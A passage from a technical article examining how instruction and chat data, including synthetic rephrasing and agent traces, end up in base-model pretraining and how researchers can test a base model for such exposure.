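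Part of the 1.9-point average gain could also come from benchmark contamination. The complete mix in this comparison was the one from the third round, and Ettinger and colleagues began removing benchmark items only after that round. They found much of the contamination in existing datasets such as Flan, sometimes in the form of whole validation or test sets. From one reading benchmark alone, DROP, they removed over 60,000 training examples. A model that trains on Flan before this cleaning has practised some of the tests, though this doesn't always help. Removing the leaked items lowered the scores on DROP and Minerva substantially but raised the GSM8K score slightly. The benchmarks also measure knowledge, mathematics and code, not whether the model behaves like an assistant.

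The other test concerned the chat template. Ettinger and colleagues trained on Tulu 3 data in three layouts and gave the resulting models the same benchmarks:

| Layout of the Tulu 3 data | GSM8K | CruxEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template written in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The arithmetic score fell from 49.43 to 0 mostly because the model trained on special tokens also produced them in its benchmark responses, which kept the scoring program from finding the answers. With the template in ordinary text, the score fell only about three points. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from introducing tokens the model had never seen in main pretraining.

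OLMo 3's developers solved this by dropping the chat template and separating the messages with blank lines. The base model therefore trained on 1.45 million requests and responses without learning the chat markers that would reveal this training. A base model that never produces chat markers may still have trained on a great deal of instruction data.

### A chat template in mid-training

The Italian company Engineering Group made the opposite choice. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens before mid-training. For mid-training, the team used only examples with explicit reasoning and formatted them all in the project's own chat template, with tags around the reasoning. In the test on OLMo 3, a template with special tokens had ruined the benchmark scores. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report no such collapse,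 presumably because they tested the model with the template used in mid-training.

The data came from three public collections built for post-training. Dolci-Think-SFT-32B, the SFT set that the Allen Institute had made for the reasoning version of OLMo 3, supplied 46% of it. So a dataset that one developer uses only for post-training can go into another developer's mid-training a few months later. The collections held about 45 billion tokens and the budget was about 100 billion, which suggests that the model saw most of the material twice.

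Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that MMLU scores rose from roughly 55% at the end of pretraining to 65.7% at the first mid-training checkpoint they evaluate. But in mid-training they also began letting the model reason in the chat template before answering, so the increase combines the effects of training with those of the new test format.

Chan and colleagues expect template markers to appear nowhere in pretraining data, but EngGPT2 is clearly an exception if mid-training counts as part of pretraining. Even before mid-training, the model would not be a clean baseline, because its last two pretraining stages both included NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 dataset. The dataset supplied 13% of the first of these stages, which covered 1.5 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It supplied 41% of the second (17% mathematics, 10% code and 14% general material), which covered 400 billion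 tokens while the learning rate fell. EngGPT2 therefore trained on about 195 billion tokens from the dataset before the learning rate began to fall, and 164 billion after.

### Instruction data throughout pretraining

EngGPT2 shows that even a stage-1 checkpoint may have been trained on more than ordinary text. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) went further with ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model from the American company Zyphra. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, they say they put long reasoning examples into every phase of pretraining because earlier research suggested that using reasoning data during pretraining brings gains that later tuning does not reproduce.

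Pretraining began with 8 trillion tokens of mainly web text, code and mathematics. A second phase of 4 trillion tokens had more code, mathematics, reasoning and instruction data. Mid-training added another 1.2 trillion tokens, of which 86.1% were long reasoning traces and only 5.7% were web text of any kind. Short instructions and worked examples made up just 1.4%, but that is around 17 billion tokens, fifteen times as much as the Tulu 3 data in OLMo 3's mix.

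Reasoning traces often run to more than 10,000 tokens, while the early phases of ZAYA1's training could handle only about 4,000 at a time. Washbourne and colleagues did not want to cut off the answers, so they shortened the reasoning:

1. If the whole conversation fits, they keep it unchanged.
2. If it is too long, they cut the end of the last piece of reasoning and keep its beginning and the final answer.
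3. If it is still too long, they also remove the reasoning from the assistant's earlier turns, but leave the answers.
4. If the answers alone don't fit, they discard the example.

The procedure is designed for samples with one or more assistant messages, so the reasoning data was already formatted as chat in the earliest phases. A researcher therefore can't be sure that even an early checkpoint from ZAYA1's pretraining had never trained on an assistant's replies.

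The SFT stage that followed looks much like mid-training. It used 660 billion tokens, three quarters of them from long reasoning traces, and web text made up 9.8% of the mix, a larger share than in mid-training. It would be hard to tell from the mix alone which of the two stages belonged to pretraining. SFT did use much longer texts, and Washbourne and colleagues say its purpose was to establish the chat template and improve instruction following.

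### Agent traces

Developers of coding models have begun to add another kind of instruction data, agent traces. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. A trace records the request, the model's actions and the output of each tool. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* notes that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent traces, so developers have to add them.

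That paper, from NVIDIA, describes its mid-training data in unusual detail. Most of the mix is natural material from software projects, such as whole code repositories and proposed changes with their discussions. Agent traces make up 10% of the mix, or about 50 billion tokens in the longest run. The collection holds over a million traces. NVIDIA reserves the best for SFT and uses the rest, including some from older models, in mid-training.

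The traces use the chat template of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and only the assistant's turns count towards the loss, as in ordinary SFT. When the researchers also included tool outputs in the loss, results after SFT got worse. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so mid-training doesn't have to coincide with annealing.

Unlike the test on OLMo 3, NVIDIA's comparison isolates the traces. The researchers gave a model 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with or without traces, and then put both versions and the original model through the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved at the first attempt:

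| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

The two SWE-bench tests measure how well the model fixes real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks. Most of the gain came from the traces, although they were a small part of the mix. The Terminal-Bench results are noisy, and after a shorter SFT of 33 billion tokens, the traces produced no improvement on that test over the original model.

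The gain persisted after SFT. All three versions were trained on the same agent tasks for 100 billion tokens, and the one that had started earlier still performed better. SFT that long didn't cancel the effect of earlier traces, so SFT on a thousand examples is unlikely to cancel the effect of earlier instruction data. However, the comparison covers long coding tasks and provides little evidence about how a model learns to answer a simple request.

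NVIDIA limits the traces to 10–15% because very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. The researchers reason that a mix made up mostly of traces would amount to a much longer SFT. Reasoning traces make up most of the mid-training used by Washbourne and colleagues, who evidently did not share this concern.

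### What developers do not disclose

Most of this is known only because developers chose to disclose it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that developers rarely state in public reports whether pretraining included instruction data. NVIDIA's researchers similarly complain that developers of coding models outline mid-training in their reports but seldom explain how they built, filtered and weighted the data. DeepSeek is an exception because it does address the question, stating that the last phase of its pretraining used only naturally occurring web text.

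Many reports that describe the data divide it into categories that do not show how much is in instruction or chat form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* divides its mid-training mix by subject, with 15% general knowledge, 30% science and technology, and 45% coding, plus 10% text kept from pretraining. It lists new material that includes tasks with checkable answers, technical passages rewritten as discussions of several turns, and questions from online communities with newly generated answers, but it gives no total for text in the form of a request and a response. It gives a figure only for a later phase of 100 billion tokens, which taught the model to handle long documents and included 15% synthetic questions, answers and instructions. Zyphra gives shares by form for ZAYA1-8B's mid-training but does not name the datasets.

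Anyone can download the weights of such models and at least test how they continue a text. When a company offers only a finished assistant, outsiders have no base model to test, so they cannot tell from the product whether the company started training on instruction data in SFT, in mid-training, or at the beginning.

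## How does synthetic rewriting put questions and answers into the main corpus?

Developers can also make instruction data by having a language model rewrite web pages they already have, sometimes as questions and answers. They then add the results of this synthetic rephrasing to the pretraining text. OLMo 3's developers added such material in mid-training, but others put it into main pretraining, where it can total trillions of tokens.

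### From a web page to a question

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a document, often one that has already passed a quality filter.
2. Prompt an instruction-tuned model to recast it in a given form, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers.
3. Discard rewrites that are malformed or don't match the source.
4. Mix the rest with ordinary text and train on both.

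Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced their version, WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had the tuned version of Mistral-7B rewrite pages from C4, a noisy web corpus, in pieces of at most 300 tokens, because rewriting longer pieces tended to lose information. They tried four styles: language for toddlers, the English of Wikipedia, terse and abstruse prose, and conversational questions and answers. They included the last because people mostly use language models that way, but the web has little text in that form. They mixed rewritten and original text one to one so that the model would still learn to handle typos and clutter.

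The table shows an invented passage in four forms. The first three rows follow WRAP, and the fourth is closer to what people ask of an assistant.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | so the ferry at Harle Bay stopped in 1961 after they built the bridge, it was twopence each way & bikes went free!! click for more old photos |
| Encyclopaedic | The Harle Bay ferry ceased operation in 1961, after the construction of a bridge. Passengers paid twopence each way, and bicycles travelled free. |
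| Question and answer | Question: Why did the Harle Bay ferry stop running? Answer: It stopped in 1961 because a bridge had replaced it. |
| Request and response | Request: Write two sentences about the Harle Bay ferry for a village leaflet. Response: Until 1961, twopence bought you a trip across Harle Bay, and your bicycle went free. Then came the bridge, and the ferry made its last crossing. |

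The rewrites drop the clutter, but the third also changes "after" to "because", which adds a plausible reason that wasn't on the page.

### What WRAP gained

Maini and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for 300 billion tokens each. On eight tests of general understanding, a model trained on C4 alone averaged 47.4, while one trained on C4 mixed with question-and-answer rewrites averaged 49.4. Both models drew on the same 85 billion tokens of original web text. The researchers estimated that rephrasing made pretraining about three times as fast.

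About 40% of the two-point gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 34.1 to 40.6 with the mixture, and to 44.0 with rewrites alone. Maini and colleagues suggest that the tuned model may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. They also argue that rephrasing adds no new knowledge, and found that the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning. These claims are roughly compatible if the corrections were rare, but the tuned model's habits may still have passed into the corpus along with its prose.

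In smaller runs, the question-and-answer style outscored the encyclopaedic one 48.4 to 46.7 on the general tests. The gap on specialised tests was larger (45.0 to 40.8), but three quarters of it came from one biomedical test on which the encyclopaedic mixture scored oddly low.

Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens of rewritten text took about 25,000 GPU hours, four times what it took to train one of their models. A developer only has to do the rewriting once, though, and can train many models on the result. In a one-to-one mixture of original and rewritten text, half of the tokens a model trains on were written by a tuned model. In these runs, that half was 150 billion tokens.

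### Two hundred million pairs

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, kept the original documents and appended questions and answers to them. They generated these with the base version of Mistral-7B, rather than a chatbot, after training it on existing datasets that pair each task with a passage, so that it would produce similar tasks for any new passage. The trained model wrote 200 million pairs, about 10 billion tokens, for 40 million web texts, which made up a fifth of their 100-billion-token corpus.

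They compared three kinds of training at equal token counts: on plain web text, on web text mixed with the datasets used to train the question writer, and on the corpus with the added pairs (which also included those datasets). Averaged over the nine benchmarks they report, the results were:

| Training data | 500M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain web text | 45.1 | 48.6 |
| Web text and existing datasets | 44.4 | not tested |
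| Web text with added pairs | 46.6 | 49.7 |

The gains over plain text are modest, but they required no extra training tokens. The middle row suggests that the existing datasets alone don't explain the gains, although its average is low because of one yes-or-no test, BoolQ, where the score fell by more than ten points.

Cheng and colleagues then tuned the two smaller models, one trained on plain text and one with the added pairs, and tracked their MMLU scores. The model trained with the pairs soon scored higher and kept improving. They infer that pretraining on similar tasks eases the transition to tuning and could greatly reduce the number of tuning steps.

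This experiment gives only limited support to that idea. The MMLU scores stayed between about 24% and 30%, and guessing gives 25%. The pairs also used templates from the same 2023 collection that supplied the tuning data, so some of the advantage may come from familiar wording. MMLU doesn't test whether a model acts like an assistant.

GPT-4 judged 77.5% of the answers in a sample of the general corpus to be accurate. If that rate holds throughout the corpus, about 45 million of the 200 million answers are wrong. The model still improved on most of the benchmarks, so it may have learned more from the form of the tasks than from individual answers.

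### How much instruction data, and what tuning adds

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, varied the amount of instruction data much more widely. They gathered about 130 million English and Japanese examples, mostly from existing datasets, and continued pretraining four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0% to 100% instruction data. They then applied SFT to each resulting model, using the same million examples.

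Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates replies to users' requests out of 10, rose with the share of instruction data. The largest gain came between 0% and 20%, and scores levelled off once the share reached around 80%. The next table compares models that continued training on raw text only with models that received equal parts of code, general, mathematical and reasoning instructions. The scores before SFT are calculated from the percentage gains that Kodama and Oda report.

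| English MT-Bench | Raw text, before SFT | Raw text, after SFT | Instructions, before SFT | Instructions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

In coding and mathematics, the models with instruction data did better before any SFT than the raw-text models did after SFT on a million examples. So for models this small, this much SFT did not make up for the missing instruction data. The raw-text models gained more from SFT, but they started from almost nothing. A researcher who looked only at the final scores would credit SFT with much of the performance that came from the earlier instruction data.

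More surprisingly, all four models scored higher on the general English questions in MT-Bench when their instruction data had been entirely Japanese than when it had been entirely English. The model that Kodama and Oda had pretrained themselves, on a corpus that was 91% English, scored 5.33 with the Japanese data and 4.51 with the English. This suggests that part of what a model learns from instruction data is how to respond, whatever the language. However, the Japanese datasets may simply have been better, and the SFT set contained both languages. On English reasoning questions, three of the four models did worse with only Japanese data.

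The 0% condition means only that Kodama and Oda added no instruction data, since all four starting models may already have seen some. The developers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 do not disclose their pretraining corpora, and Kodama and Oda say that these two models may or may not have seen instruction data before the experiment. They allow that a small number of pairs may have slipped into the other two models' corpora as well.

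### Answers, prose and the assistant's role

Rewritten text can teach a model to answer questions about a passage, to write like the model that did the rewriting, and to behave like an assistant towards a user. A developer can add one of these while adding much less of the others.

Cheng and colleagues' pairs mostly teach the first. Their example is a text about school clubs followed by the question "What club does Helen like?", which makes no sense without the text. The most common tasks in their corpus were common-sense reasoning, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. People rarely ask an assistant to do any of these.

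Rewriting can add a chat model's prose to the corpus even when it adds no questions, as the encyclopaedic rewrites show. How much it adds depends on the method. *RePro* (2025) describes two alternatives to WRAP. ReWire has the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 Instruct reason about each page and rewrite it, so the new text is the chat model's own. ProX uses a chat model only to work out small editing programs, which a much smaller model learns to apply to the original page, so most of the human author's wording should survive. None of these experiments directly measures how much a model picks up the rewriter's style, but in pretraining it is trained to predict every word the rewriter wrote.

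The assistant's role is harder to isolate. The best evidence comes from *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), which trained models from scratch on instructions and answers alone, with no ordinary pretraining text. It turned millions of queries that people had typed into search engines, forums and chatbots into about 18 million templates with blanks, such as a request to compare two things. For each web document, it retrieved six suitable templates, and a small model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be copied from the document. A judge model then discarded pairs that it scored below 4 out of 5, which left over a billion pairs.

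The requests resemble what users ask an assistant, but the page's original author wrote most of the words in the answers. About 15% of the instructions came from templates based on logs of people talking to chatbots.

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of this text and compared them with models trained on other versions of the same corpus, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, which comes with several kinds of synthetic text, including rephrased pages and a large set of questions and answers. They tested the models on MixEval, which consists largely of knowledge questions; MT-Bench-101, which rates replies out of 10; and AlpacaEval, which compares replies to everyday requests.

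| Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | AlpacaEval wins against FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 24.0% | 3.5 | 36.4% |
| Rephrased in the manner of WRAP | 22.8% | 3.6 | 34.9% |
| Nemotron-CC questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 23.9% |
| Nemotron-CC synthetic mixture | 24.5% | 3.6 | 34.1% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

Training on Nemotron-CC's questions and answers raised the MixEval score by about three points over ordinary web text, but the resulting model won fewer comparisons on everyday requests than the one trained on ordinary text. Learning to answer questions about a passage evidently didn't make the model a better assistant, at least at this size. FineInstructions, which has more varied requests, improved on ordinary text on both measures. WRAP-style rephrasing didn't improve the MixEval score, perhaps because Nemotron-CC's pages had already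 passed a quality filter and needed less cleaning up than C4's.

The comparison somewhat favours FineInstructions. All its training text used the layout "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and the model trained on ordinary web text was tested in that layout without having been trained on it. Patel and colleagues reply that the other synthetic methods also use questions and answers, and that each was tested in its own layout. This answers the objection for those methods but not for the model trained on ordinary text. They also concede that their model would probably be worse at predicting ordinary documents, which is what a base model is supposed to do.

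### A "true base" model with synthetic text

In January 2026, the American company Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Arcee AI saved it after 10 trillion of 17 trillion pretraining tokens, before the learning rate began to fall. The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists its instruction data as "None". The announcement, *Trinity Large*, says that most base releases have some instruction data "baked in", and recommends TrueBase to researchers who want to see what a model learns from pretraining data alone.

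That data included a lot of rewritten text. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. The rephrasing methods built on BeyondWeb, a 2025 project led by Maini, and included turning web pages into question-and-answer pairs, making the tone more like a teacher's, and reorganising the content.

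Sirovatka and colleagues don't say how many of these tokens fell within TrueBase's 10 trillion, but their other figures allow an estimate. DatologyAI prepared 20 trillion tokens in phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion, and the model trained on 17 trillion in the same proportions. The first phase therefore lasted about 11 trillion tokens, and TrueBase comes from near its end. (The announcement gives phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion, which would put TrueBase exactly at the end of the first.) If synthetic text was spread evenly over the corpus, TrueBase saw about

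$$10 \times \frac{8}{20} = 4 \text{ trillion}$$

synthetic tokens. The number could be lower, but not zero if all 8 trillion went into the corpus. The last two phases had room for only 7 trillion, so at least 1 trillion must have been in the first, and TrueBase would have seen roughly three quarters of that.

This minimum covers all synthetic text, including code. The rephrased web pages alone could just have fitted into the last two phases, but they probably weren't all there, because those phases shifted from web text towards code, mathematics and science. Sirovatka and colleagues don't report what share of the rewrites were questions and answers. If the share was only 1% of the 4 trillion tokens, TrueBase trained on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers, about 36 times as much text as the Tulu 3 data in OLMo 3's mid-training.

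Arcee AI probably uses "instruction data" to mean datasets that developers build for tuning, and the label may well be accurate in that sense. Sirovatka and colleagues mention one such dataset, Flan, only in the later training on long documents, which TrueBase never had. But a question and its answer are also a request and a response that fulfils it, and here a language model wrote them. TrueBase is therefore very unlikely to be a clean baseline, despite its name.

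The model is still more useful than most base models for studying small tuning sets. If one of these sets turned it into a good assistant, researchers could rule out annealing as the cause. If the label is right, they could also rule out a tuning dataset hidden in the pretraining data. The rewritten questions and answers would remain a possible explanation.

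## How can one tell whether a base model has seen instruction data?

Outsiders know that Trinity-Large-TrueBase trained on rewritten text only because Arcee AI publicly described its data. A developer's description is the best evidence of what a base model trained on, and if the corpus is public, anyone can search it to check the description. Most developers publish neither in enough detail, so outsiders have to test the model itself. These tests provide weaker evidence because very different training data can lead to the same output.

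### Developers' documents

A developer that reports using instruction data in pretraining, as the Chinese team Qwen did for Qwen2, has little reason to make this up. A denial is weaker evidence because it depends on what the developer counts as instruction data. If a developer doesn't mention instruction data, that is hardly evidence at all.

A model's documentation can also be ambiguous. On the 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen calls the model "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Qwen also says it trained the control tokens of its chat template so that people can fine-tune the model efficiently without training the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The model has therefore probably seen these tokens in some text, but Qwen doesn't disclose what that text was or how much of it the model saw.

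The second label may be left over from the chat version's card. One user, who wanted a clean starting point for experiments, asked Qwen whether the model had been through SFT, safety training, or mid-training on chat or instruction data. As of July 2026, the thread had no answer.

### Searching a public corpus

If the corpus is public, one can start by searching it for chat markers and phrases typical of chat data. A search for "as a large language model" will find pasted conversations, but also news stories about chatbots, so someone has to read the results. A search for speaker labels would miss the Tulu 3 examples in OLMo 3's mid-training mix, because the developers had removed the chat template.

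Searching for the text of known tuning sets is more reliable. Ettinger and colleagues built a tool that does this kind of search for benchmark questions. It samples short word sequences from each training document at regular intervals, looks them up among the benchmark items, and checks how far any match extends in both directions. An early version handled the reading test DROP incorrectly because each item is a short question about a long passage. They fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. A search for tuning data would also need to match the parts of each example separately, since developers often change the layout.

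Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe a system that starts from a model's reply instead of a search phrase. OLMoTrace finds passages of the reply in the training data of OLMo models and displays the documents that contain them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training. The system works in five steps:

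1. Find the longest spans of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. A span may not start or end inside a word, and it may contain a full stop or line break only at its end.
2. Keep the spans that are least likely by chance, judged by multiplying the overall frequencies of their tokens. This favours long spans with uncommon words. A reply of 458 tokens keeps 23 spans.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span.
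4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the reply.

A suffix array makes the first step fast. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts there, meaning the text from that position to the end. Suffixes that begin with the same words are therefore next to each other, and a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, about 42 times for 4.6 trillion entries.

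To find the longest match from a given word onwards, the program looks up the whole rest of the reply. Suppose the rest is "the ferry stopped in 1961 after a storm". The corpus doesn't contain this text, but it would fall between "the ferry stopped in 1960" and "the ferry stopped in 1961 because" in the list. The longest match must be the beginning of one of these two neighbours, so the program needs only one lookup per starting position. Here the match is "the ferry stopped in 1961". In a trial with 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.5 seconds per reply.

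A researcher could run a base model's most assistant-like replies through such a system and check which stage of training the matches come from. The researcher would still need to read the matching documents, because a match cannot run past a line break. It therefore cannot cover both a request and its response if a blank line separates them, as in OLMo 3's mid-training data. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the reply.

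Word-for-word search also misses near copies. In an example from *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), OLMo 2, after post-training, wrote an arithmetic question that matched one in the post-training data except for the incorrect answer options and some framing. The pair scored 0.70 on a standard measure of string similarity, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for a near copy. It scored 0.986 when compared using an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as numbers. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches they found. But they compared the model's output with only 939,000 tuning examples, and doing the same for a corpus of billions of documents would take far more computation.

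### What can mislead a test on the model

If the pretraining corpus is not public, researchers can examine only the model's weights, and two kinds of text can mislead almost any test on them. Ordinary web dialogue can make a model respond somewhat like an assistant even if its corpus contains no chatbot output and no added instruction data. Instruction data stored as plain paragraphs can go undetected because it leaves few of the signs that testers look for.

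| Test | False positive from web dialogue | False negative from plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Interviews and forum threads come out as conversations | Requests and responses read like an ordinary article |
| Bare question | FAQ pages make an answer likely | The data put a passage before each question, so a question alone gets no answer |
| Chat template | Interviews teach the model to take turns after speaker labels | The model never saw the markers and writes nonsense |
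| End of turn | Short question-and-answer pages end after the answer | Several exchanges share a document, so the model adds another question |
| Maker's name | Conversations with voice assistants supply a name | The data contain tasks and answers but no introductions |
| Refusal | People refuse requests in forums and fiction | The data contain solved problems but no refusals |
| Likelihood | Human advice pages favour assistant-like wording | The tester uses a chat template that the data lacked |

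### Free generation from an empty prompt

A tester can give the model only the start-of-document token, sample many continuations, and count how many contain a request and a response. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used this kind of sampling, 256 tokens at a time, to recover memorised text. The method still works well on OLMo 3, a recent base model. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the longest passage that the model's output shared with the training data averaged 53 tokens without a prompt and 27 when the prompt was the opening of a training document.

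These samples do not represent the corpus evenly. Another model in the same study, DFM Decoder, mostly wrote Danish when it had no prompt. Its output contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from a Danish corpus in 11% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the other corpus tested. A model might likewise have trained on many conversations but seldom produce one unprompted. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) also found that each model family has distinct topic preferences. A tester should therefore compare several families, preferably including an old one such as Pythia, whose public corpus predates ChatGPT.

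*Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, a Hugging Face discussion, includes an informal version of this test. The user djstrong reported that Qwen base models wrote instructions when given a single word or simple phrase. In the example, some questions about love turn into a multiple-choice task about whether two questions are paraphrases, with an answer. After an end-of-document marker, a new exchange begins in which "Human:" asks for the next sentence of a story and "Assistant:" supplies it.

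The multiple-choice task looks like the templated items in Flan, and the exchange after the marker is close to an unprompted sample, since a new document starts there. But the evidence is anecdotal, because the user posted only one output and didn't name the exact model or say how many attempts they made. The managers of the leaderboard where the discussion took place said they had asked Qwen's developers and were waiting for a response.

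Formatting is a less direct clue. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a classifier that identified which of four model families wrote a text from its markdown alone (the symbols for headings, bold type and lists). It was right 77.7% of the time for instruction-tuned models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper attributes the lower figure to base models writing mostly plain prose. A base model that keeps producing headings and bullet points may therefore have seen instruction data, but it could also have learned them from code repositories, where documentation is often in markdown. Plain prose doesn't rule out instruction data, which can be plain too.

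### Bare questions and chat templates

The "capital of France" example is one test. A base model that gives the answer and stops may have been trained on instruction data, or it may just have read many FAQ pages. Commands are more informative than questions because fewer of them appear on web pages with a response attached. A tester might ask for a two-line notice that the library is closed on Monday, with no label or template, and see whether the model writes the notice or continues the request. Researchers have tested Qwen2.5 without a template in the debate about how models learn to reason.

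Benchmarks can also help detect instruction data, on a larger scale. Another participant in the Qwen discussion noted that the base models scored about 40 on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and argued that a true base model should score about 15 or less. That limit is one user's rule of thumb, and a more capable model might exceed it without having seen instruction data.

Testers can also prompt the base model with its tuned version's chat template. A base model that has never trained on the template's special tokens normally won't respond to them in a meaningful way. Barbero and colleagues used a template to extract training data from tuned models. They gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn, so that the model wrote both the user's request and the reply. Over 1,000 samples, the average similarity to the nearest post-training example was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when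 they gave it only an end-of-document marker. If a base model responds to the same markers with a sensible request and reply, it has very probably trained on text in that template.

While preparing an experiment on refusals for *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that two base models differed in how well they handled a chat template. To their surprise, the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well with Qwen's chat template. Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they renamed the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. The Qwen result suggests that the base model had been trained on the template. The Gemma result is weak evidence about that model's training, since any instruction data in it may have used a different format.

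A chat template in a model's downloaded files is even weaker evidence. djstrong took the one in Qwen's tokenizer settings as a sign of instruction training, but a developer can ship the same settings file with both the base and chat models.

Whether the model stops after its reply is a separate clue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model continues until it produces an end-of-sequence token or runs out of space. A chat model learns to produce an end marker when its reply is complete. Qwen has separate markers for the end of a turn and the end of a document, but most software allows only one stopping token, so Qwen uses the end-of-turn marker. Testers should therefore check the raw tokens as well as where the displayed text ends.

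If a base model produces an end-of-turn marker after an answer, that is strong evidence of training on chat data, because ordinary web pages don't contain the marker as a special token. An end-of-document marker after a short answer is weaker evidence. OLMo 3 was trained on many short question-and-answer items from Reddit that end soon after the answer, but a model could also learn to stop early from short web pages.

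### Names and refusals

The name that a base model gives for its maker is hard to interpret. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026) rejected the idea that a wrong name always means training on another model's output. The commenter said that some models with pre-2022 pretraining data claimed to be Siri or Alexa after being tuned on examples that gave them no name. These models evidently took a well-known assistant's name from older text.

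A model can also be trained on a lot of text about chatbots without starting to identify as one. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares base models from Pythia and OLMo, whose corpora date from different periods, and follows OLMo through training. Its measure of whether OLMo identifies itself stayed flat over four trillion tokens. A base model that gives no name may therefore still have seen a lot of chatbot text.

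Refusals seem to be stronger evidence, because declining a harmful request is typical of a tuned assistant. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models closely resembled those of a chat model.

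Commenters replied that the pretraining data for Qwen and Gemma was probably not plain web text. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2 and may well have done the same for its predecessor, Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. If such a filter removes many examples of someone complying with a harmful request, refusals will make up a larger share of the remaining examples. Kissane and colleagues accepted that they knew too little about either corpus and added this to the post's limitations.

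LLaMA 1's refusals are harder to explain this way, because its web data all dates from before November 2022, yet it also refused about half of the harmful requests. A commenter who had stressed filtering and synthetic data withdrew that comment because of this result, but still thought these two factors could help explain why newer models refuse more eloquently.

Another reply reported that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began by describing a polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. The label "Assistant" alone may make refusal more likely. One commenter pointed out that human assistants refuse things too, and another that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

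The wording of a refusal is therefore better evidence than the refusal rate. LLaMA 1 often refused in a few blunt words, while its chat version gave long, moralising explanations. This evidence is still uncertain, because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the request.

The other user observation concerns DeciLM-7B, a base model from Deci. In a post titled *I thought this was a base model*, a user complained that it denied being able to do many things and was really "an assistant model". The user gave no examples of its output, so readers can't tell whether the model used a chatbot's phrases or just responded badly to the prompts. The complaint is best treated as a reason to run the other tests.

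### Comparing likelihoods before and after mid-training

All the tests so far use text that the model produces. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can detect smaller changes, including ones that never show up in a sample. Researchers already use probabilities to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. *PDR* (2026) defines such a method as one that computes a score for the text from the model's output and counts the text as training data if the score reaches a threshold. To detect instruction data in general, the tester can compare the probabilities of two styles of reply.

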